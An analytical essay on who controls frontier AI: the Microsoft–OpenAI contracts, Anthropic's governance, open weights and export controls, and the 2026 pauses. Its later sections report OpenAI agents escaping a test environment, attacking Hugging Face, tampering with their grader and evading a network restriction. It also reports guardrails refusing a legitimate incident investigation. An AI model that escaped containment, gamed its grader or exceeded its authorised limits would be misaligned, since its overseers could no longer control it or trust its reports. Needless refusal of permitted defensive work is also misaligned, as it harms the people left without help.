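Model weights and the code for running or fine-tuning a model are not research under these definitions, so Microsoft's rights to them didn't end with AGI. But a model that OpenAI intended only for internal use did count as research. If OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own staff, Microsoft could apparently still claim rights to it until 2030 or the verification of AGI. OpenAI does not explain in its summary who decides which guardrails are appropriate, or whether an order from the safety committee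 would also bind Microsoft. If the full contract doesn't settle these questions either, ownership won't settle them neatly, because the owner has already licensed the weights.

### The agreement of April 2026

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed with Amazon to use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but did not go to court. On 27 April the two companies announced new terms, which OpenAI (2026) summarises:

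| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Clouds on which OpenAI can sell | Azure for access through programming interfaces, any cloud for other products | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

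The payments no longer depend on "OpenAI's technology progress". Willison had noted that the companies left the AGI provision unchanged in February, but he and Directions on Microsoft both take this phrase to mean that the provision no longer applies. If they are right, OpenAI gave up a bargaining threat and Microsoft gave up exclusivity.

The change also affects what each company gains from a release. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20 per cent, so a model that earned OpenAI $10 billion would bring Microsoft $2 billion. Once total payments reach the cap, another release would bring Microsoft no further payments, though it would still gain as a shareholder and from its own sales of the model. Under the old terms, OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would have ended the payments. With that reason gone, OpenAI's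 future statements about its models' abilities are probably a little more believable.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, sued OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He claimed they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a profit-making business. Musk had also tried to buy control in February 2025, when he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, but its board refused.

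After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury of nine took about two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors found Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, and that they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk vowed to appeal.

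The judgment therefore establishes only that Musk came too late to challenge the recapitalisation, not that the recapitalisation was lawful. It also left open how far a court would go to hold an AI company to a charitable purpose. American states normally leave enforcement of such purposes to their attorneys general, so a member of the public who fears harm from a model usually can't sue over a charity's mission. The people who would bear the loss of 15 in the earlier example depend on an attorney general to act for them, and in 2025 two attorneys general chose to negotiate.

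### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no non-profit parent. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special share that lets them choose some of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

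In early October 2026, Anthropic's trust had not filled all the board seats that would give it a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counts seven seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected one. The trust could fill the other four but had left one vacant since May. With three directors on each side, a vote could tie, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break the tie. The trust could have gained a majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

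Anthropic described a new structure when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), control of the company is separate from any claim on its profits:

| Share class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the other directors | None |
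| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public and existing investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Investors who buy Class A shares will have 49.9 per cent of the general vote however many shares Anthropic sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four people can decide most shareholder votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

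The trust has less power over models than its majority might suggest. It has no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, but not a veto of its own. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell too.

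Who can override the trust is less clear. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's pre-offering charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has given its managers and staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised in 2023 by threatening to leave. This would protect the company against eccentric trustees, but it would also prevent the trust from stopping a release that both the founders and the employees strongly wanted.

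If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, although he sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic tells investors in a filing that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The law allows this but does little to require it. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing leaves the company "wiggle room". The outsiders in the example depend on Anthropic's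 trustees and founders to care about them, just as they depend on OpenAI's committee to do so.

### Control beyond ownership

The economist Cecilia Rikap thinks studying boards and shares misses much of the power in the industry. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) she describes large technology companies as intellectual monopolies, which keep privileged access to knowledge many other organisations help produce. Universities and start-ups each work on part of a problem, and only the large company can combine the results and profit from them. She applies this to AI in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), arguing that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon steer start-ups they do not own. A start-up takes their investment, often partly as credit for cloud services, builds its product on their systems and sells it through their online marketplaces.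 The large company learns what works and collects a fee from each sale.

Her evidence comes largely from records of who funds AI start-ups and who writes research papers with whom. Microsoft and Google are near the centre of the co-authorship network at leading AI conferences. In earlier work with Bengt-Åke Lundvall, she found that large technology companies publish with many universities but share very few patents with them. These patterns fit her theory, but they don't prove control. A company can be central because researchers like its equipment and salaries, and a joint paper doesn't show who chose the topic.

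The events of November 2023 are better evidence for Rikap's argument, because Microsoft influenced who ran OpenAI without having a vote on its board. The licence also supports the argument. It has let Microsoft draw on OpenAI's models and methods while building up its own AI research, and Microsoft no longer needs to exclude others from the models to benefit from them.

OpenAI's deal with Amazon is evidence against her view. If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI through its cloud contracts, it would probably not have let a rival supply 2 gigawatts of chips, or given up its right of first refusal and later its exclusive licence. OpenAI used its growing number of potential suppliers to loosen the contract, as the property-rights theory predicts when a party's alternatives improve. Microsoft would also be hurt by losing OpenAI, because a customer that has promised to buy $250 billion of services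 is hard to replace.

Rikap could answer that OpenAI escaped one large technology company by turning to another, which is also set to be both its investor and its supplier. That seems right about the industry as a whole, but it explains control less well, because two suppliers competing for OpenAI's business can't easily impose conditions on it unless they agree on them. OpenAI is freer in its dealings with any single supplier than it was in 2023.

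Adding suppliers does not limit what Microsoft can do with the models it already has. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to approve the release of powerful models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine Bing in India in late 2022, without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed that it had.

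## Openly released weights: an asset its owner can no longer withhold

OpenAI could sell Microsoft an exclusive licence, and later sell the same models through other clouds, because it kept the weights private. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that power, although it may still legally own them. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and in 2026 American and Chinese officials both considered restricting them.

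### How law turns an asset into capital

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, in *Empire of Law*, the first chapter of her book *The Code of Capital* (2019), argues that capital has two ingredients, an asset and a legal code. The asset can be a field, a promise to pay or a string of digital code. Lawyers turn it into capital with contracts, property rights, collateral, trusts, corporations and bankruptcy law, which can give its holder four advantages:

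- Priority: the holder's claim ranks above other people's claims to the same asset.
- Durability: the claim lasts, even when other creditors would like to seize the asset.
- Universality: the claim binds everyone, including people who never agreed to it. This takes a state that will enforce it.
- Convertibility: the holder can exchange the asset for state money when no private buyer wants it.

An asset doesn't need all four. In a summary for ProMarket, Pistor writes that an asset with three is already much more likely to generate wealth. Her definition is also wider than those of the economists and Marx, because wild land with a title deed can qualify even though nobody produced it and nobody works on it for a wage.

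*The Political Economy of Private Law* objects that Pistor, in *The Code of Capital*, uses "wealth creation" to mean sometimes producing wealth and sometimes owning assets durably, and that she mostly explains the second. This weakness matters for AI because a model can be extremely productive without making anyone a durable owner.

### The four tests applied to weights

The owner of private weights relies mainly on trade secrecy. American law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue a thief, but not a rival who independently trains a similar model. Contracts with staff, customers and cloud providers add duties, but bind only those who signed them.

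Copyright would bind everyone, but it may not apply to model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically. Engineers choose the data and the method, but the courts have not settled whether those choices are enough. Whether the weights infringe the copyright in someone else's book is a separate question.

A publisher normally attaches a licence to the file. The widely used Apache License 2.0 generally lets people use the weights commercially, modify them and pass them on if they keep the required notices, as Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* explains. The licence's copyright permission is irrevocable. If the weights turn out not to be protected by copyright, even the duty to keep the notices may be hard to enforce against someone who got the file from a third party.

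| Attribute | Private weights | Weights published under a permissive licence |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The owner and secured lenders rank ahead of other creditors | Same ranking, but the file has almost no resale value |
| Durability | Lasts as long as the secret does | The secret is gone, and the publisher can't revoke the licence |
| Universality | Works against thieves, but not against independent developers | At most, the licence conditions |
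| Convertibility | No guaranteed buyer | No guaranteed buyer |

Suppose a developer owes $200 million to a bank, secured by its weights, and another $200 million to suppliers. It goes bankrupt, and the weights sell for $300 million. The bank recovers everything, and the suppliers share the remaining $100 million, or 50 cents per dollar owed. If the developer had published the weights, no buyer would pay $300 million for a file anyone could download. The bank would still have first claim on the proceeds, but the sale would raise almost nothing.

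Publishing a model's weights leaves the model as useful as before but destroys most of what its owner can charge for it. This supports Pistor's view that usefulness alone does not make an asset capital. But she also holds that the legal coding, rather than the asset itself, protects the holder. Encryption and locked buildings provide much of the protection for private weights, and a court can't restore a secret once copies have spread. Pistor could reply that employees with access keep the secret partly because they fear a lawsuit or prison.

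A company can also turn a published model back into capital. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, which makes the programming assistant Cursor, used Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 as the base for its proprietary coding model. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but Anysphere can keep its additional training secret and charge for the result.

### The letter of July 2026

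Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026. They were responding to talk of an American ban on Chinese open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

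The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, let customers avoid depending on one supplier, and let more people find and fix faults. They want the government to expand access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models.

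Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that releasing weights gives people access to a corporate product but no say over the data, chips or working conditions behind it. Most developers that release weights also withhold the training data and the full training code, so users can alter the finished model but can't reproduce it. In the property terms used earlier, the public possesses a copy of the model, but the developer still controls what is needed to make the next one.

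The signatories did not commit to publishing anything, and several keep their best models private. In mid-July the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot promised to publish them by 27 July. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. American companies have since released stronger private models, including GPT-6 Astra, so that ranking does not show the current gap.

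Many customers accept a somewhat weaker model because it is cheap. Uren, citing a congressional report, writes that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as Chinese ones. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60 per cent of American token requests on it went to open models, most of them Chinese. That share excludes companies that run the models on their own machines.

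### What the publisher loses and the user gains

Suppose a developer discovers, a month after release, that its model gives usable instructions for a dangerous attack. If the weights are private, the developer can filter such requests the same day, search its records for people who made them and close their accounts. The developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch if the weights are public. People who wanted the instructions have the least reason to switch. They can also train the model a little further to remove its tendency to refuse, and share the altered copy.

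Releasing a model's weights moves many safety decisions from the developer to the user. Some users take precautions. DoorDash, a delivery company, told the congressional authors that it treats a model's inputs and outputs as untrusted and uses overlapping guardrails. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A criminal who downloads the same model can skip these precautions.

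Open weights also protect users from a developer's bad decisions. When OpenAI's agents broke into the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, the leading private models refused to analyse records of the attack because their guardrails misclassified the investigation as hacking. Hugging Face's staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models, but the example still shows that a filter the developer controls can block a defender in an emergency, and that the defender can't switch it off.

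The same article recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models. By that standard, publishing the second-best open model adds little risk. The test's weakness is that companies can apply it one release at a time. Ten successive models could each be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first.

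In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Moonshot cannot do the same with Kimi K2.5 because it released the weights openly. It could refuse to supply later models to Anysphere, Cursor's developer, or sue over a breach of the licence, but Anysphere would still have the K2.5 weights.

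OpenAI's decision followed a competitor's purchase of its customer, so it was not obviously about safety. But a company that can cut off a customer because of who owns it can use the same power to cut off one that is misusing a model. Customers who fear losing access because of their ownership therefore have a reason to prefer open weights, even if they would welcome a company cutting off customers for misuse.

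### Why a company gives away its weights

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that technology companies therefore try to make the complements of their products as cheap as possible.

Suppose customers buy (100 − 10p) million subscriptions to an AI service, where p is the total price of a subscription in dollars. The computing for each subscription costs $3, of which $1 is the chip maker's profit. The developer of a private model charges another $3.

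| | Private model | Equally good free model |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | $6 | $3 |
| Subscriptions sold | 40 million | 70 million |
| Chip maker's profit | $40 million | $70 million |
| Income from the model | $120 million | None |

The chip maker gains $30 million if a free model appears, so it would profit from developing one for less than that and giving it away. But if it owned the only good model, it would earn $160 million by selling access and only $70 million by publishing the weights. The explanation therefore works best for a company that enters the market late or couldn't charge much for its model.

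Much of the evidence fits. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent them out, and all six signed the letter. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer a published model, and that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the Chinese strategy of giving away the model and selling the technology around it to that of Huawei, the telecoms company.

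Moonshot fits less well because it mainly develops models. If Amazon hosts Kimi K3, Amazon earns the money for the computing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) offers the alternative explanation that Chinese developers gave up revenue to gain trust, users and a recognised name while they were catching up. The Chinese government has also encouraged them. President Xi Jinping presented open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. If reputation is the motive, a developer may stop publishing weights once it reaches the frontier and has customers willing to pay.

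### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site on which developers publish weights. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*, Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.93 billion, with roughly $11.9 billion going to investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. Users had shared at least three million models on the site. Buying the site will not give Nvidia the rights to those models, so it must be paying mostly for the company's software, staff and position between publishers and users.

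In Pistor's terms, Hugging Face's shares have much stronger legal protection than the files on its site. The shares give their holder an exclusive claim to the business that everyone else must respect, whereas anyone may download most of the files. A company that wants to profit from open weights does better to own something others can't copy, such as chips or the site where people look for models.

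The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Huang has promised that the site will remain open to competitors' technology and won't require Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that on 4 December Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

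The owner of the site will have some power over safety. It can refuse an upload, check files for malicious code, or require users to identify themselves before they download. This power matters most in the first hours, before copies spread. After that, deleting a model's page makes the model harder to find, but people who downloaded it still have their copies, and another site can host it. Nvidia also sells chips that people use to run these models, so it has a financial reason not to be strict.

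### Proposals to restrict publication

China's draft rules of 16 October 2026 are the most detailed. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of three tests:

- It has at least two trillion weights.
- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance or usage.

Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that customers abroad could still use a Chinese model through a website or programming interface, because the developer would keep the weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences, so the effect of the controls depends on how freely officials grant them. The Commerce Ministry gives safety reasons for the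 controls, including keeping AI under human control. ChinaTalk sees protecting Chinese intellectual property as another purpose.

Officials would exempt anything already public, which is sensible because they couldn't recall it. But the exemption gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect. A proposal meant to slow release could therefore speed it up and leave less time for testing.

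Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, and AI companies to have a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill, by contrast, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights. A licensing law might also have to survive a First Amendment challenge, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

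Two proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on a risk assessment. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law, in exchange for publishing capable models on a schedule once each has passed an independent evaluation. Both put the safety decision before release, because a developer can't withhold a model afterwards. Their success depends on testers finding the dangers in time and anticipating what others might add to the model by training it further.

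### Governing compute because weights escape

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should pay particular attention to compute because data, algorithms and trained models are so easy to share. Chips are easier to withhold, and only a few companies supply them. Officials can also count chips and measure what they do. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A government could therefore learn who is training large models, direct chips towards beneficial uses, and enforce limits.

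They also listed reasons why it might fail. Better algorithms and chips reduce the compute needed for a given ability, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and companies will try to evade controls. They warned that control over compute could concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small users alone.

Governments have since adopted parts of the argument. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in an American executive order in 2023 and in Californian law, and now appears in China's draft. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for some data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chip restrictions seem to limit what Chinese developers can train. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group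 Epoch AI, puts their largest training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* (Colville) puts GPT-6 Astra at the threshold.

The same estimate exposes a weakness. If it covers Kimi K3, then a model that ranked fourth in the world in July would have escaped a rule based only on training compute. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. A common approximation is:

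training operations = 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them per token, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. If it used all its weights for every token, training would take about 6.7 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold. This difference may be why Chinese officials added tests based on size and ranking.

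Evasion is also a concern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

Controlling chips is least effective at restricting a model once its weights are published. The Atlantic Council reports that laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory can now run models of about 120 billion weights, and no government could practically supervise every laptop. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a server, because even at half a byte per weight its file would be 1,400 gigabytes, about eleven times such a laptop's memory. Cloud companies could keep a dangerous model of that size from most casual users by refusing to host it, but they could not stop an organisation that already had the file and owned a few servers from running it.

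## The pauses of 2026: whether competing owners can stop

A developer that keeps its weights private can halt a model's training or delay its release. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, and both said the whole industry should slow down. Robert Brenner and Ellen Meiksins Wood developed their theory of social property relations to explain the history of farming, but it also suggests why companies that are legally free to stop may be unable to stop for long.

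### Why market-dependent producers can't hold back

Brenner asked why farming became steadily more productive in early modern England but stagnated in much of Europe, where people also had markets and wanted to be richer. In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), he looked for the answer in how people held land. Peasants who possessed their plots usually grew a little of everything, because a family that specialised in one crop could starve if that crop failed. If a neighbour found a cheaper way to grow wheat, these peasants lost nothing by ignoring it.

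Many English tenants held their land on leases at market rents. For them, the argument runs as follows:

1. A tenant has to pay rent in money, so he has to sell what he grows.
2. Other farmers sell the same crops and bid for the same land, so the most efficient of them set the prices and rents that everyone faces.
3. A tenant whose costs stay higher than theirs can't afford the rent and loses the farm when his lease runs out.
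4. The remaining farmers are the ones who cut their costs, and each improvement raises the standard for the rest.

Suppose a farm produces wheat worth £100 and the tenant spends £70 growing it. He can pay at most £30 in rent. A neighbour who could grow the same wheat for £50 can offer the landlord £40 and still keep £10. The tenant may dislike the neighbour's methods, perhaps because they put labourers out of work, but he has to adopt them or leave.

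Wood argues in *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999) that capitalism began when producers were compelled to compete in markets to keep their livelihoods. Merchants had treated markets as an opportunity for centuries before that. Under this compulsion, a kind farmer and a greedy one must keep their costs at roughly the same level, so their characters make less difference to what they do.

Historians dispute the English evidence. Robert Allen argues in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) that small farmers with secure tenure achieved much of the rise in yields. If he is right, people also improve their methods without the threat of eviction. That weakens Brenner's explanation of how growth began, but a tenant who does face eviction still has to keep improving.

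### What the theory predicts for AI developers

An AI developer that rents its chips is in a similar position to the tenant. Its competitors would gladly hire its staff, and its customers can switch to another model. If it stops improving its models while others continue, it loses revenue and eventually its chips and staff. Brenner's reasoning therefore predicts that a developer's restraint will be brief, conditional on its rivals, or collective. A developer that voluntarily gave up its position, alone and for a long time, would be good evidence against the theory.

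But short pauses are weak evidence for the theory, because a developer that stopped to repair a fault would start again after the repair even if it had no competitors. Testing Brenner's claim requires finding out whether the repair or the competition determined how long the pause lasted.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two equally good developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5. If only one races, it wins. Each developer that races also adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster costing each of them 30, an expected loss of 3. One developer's results are then:

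| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 5 | −3 |
| It races | 7 | −1 |

Each developer does better by 2 if it races, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −1, although both would have 5 if they paused. But racing raises a developer's expected winnings by 5, so it will pause on its own once it puts the loss from a disaster above 50. If the prize were worth 20, the loss would have to exceed 100.

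*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a more general model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model also includes the gap between the competitors and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The model implies that this ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

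Real developers also choose repeatedly. A developer that pauses can start again if its rival races, so pausing is less risky than in the table as long as the developer can see what its rival is doing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change supports Brenner more directly than any other event of 2026, because Anthropic made its restraint depend on its competitive position.

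Yet Anthropic also held back a model, Mythos, from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic acted alone, and four months is a long time in an industry where companies release new models every few weeks.

The two decisions are compatible if a lead gives a developer time to wait, as savings do for a farmer. A developer three months ahead of its rivals can hold back a new model for about three months before they catch up, while it goes on selling its existing models. Anthropic could hold Mythos back because it was ahead, which is the condition it had attached to pausing. But competition did not force it to use its lead this way, so Brenner's theory better explains why Anthropic's restraint was limited than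 why it showed restraint at all.

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development (Felstead, 2026). Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's pledge at the time as applying only if every rival did the same.

### What the companies stopped from August onwards

In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, says hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face and that they tried to compromise the system grading their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on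 hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got around a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a wider pause on its most capable models. It said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and gave no date. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

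By late October Anthropic had decided to postpone pretraining (the main training run on a large body of text) for its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the decision, reports that Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

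| Month of 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Four months |
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
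| September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| By October | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | At least six weeks |

The length of OpenAI's pauses seems to have depended at least as much on the repair as on competition. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks more costly, since OpenAI gave up a product it had been about to sell. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so an owner who cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

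Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay. The financial cost is probably less significant, since Anthropic is short of compute and can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This shows why a developer might be afraid to stop alone, but it doesn't fit well with a simple version of Brenner's theory. Google designs its own chips and has a large income from advertising, so it should find a pause easier than Anthropic does. Market dependence can explain why a developer in a weak position keeps going, but a strong developer's decision to continue needs another explanation, such as how much it could gain or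 what its shareholders expect.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and Truthout reports that the total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to Brenner's explanation.

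The signatories included senior managers such as Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 per cent of the staff at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

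Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The statement was therefore hardly an example of workers pressuring their employers. Truthout objects that the proposal takes private ownership for granted and could make the same few companies indispensable in writing the rules meant to restrain them.

OpenAI's staff put pressure on their employer in November 2023, when they threatened to move to Microsoft. Staff who want the work to stop can't use that threat, because moving to a competitor would only move the work. They would have to refuse to work for any frontier developer and give up their pay and perhaps valuable shares. Employees with shares also gain from the progress that the statement proposes to slow.

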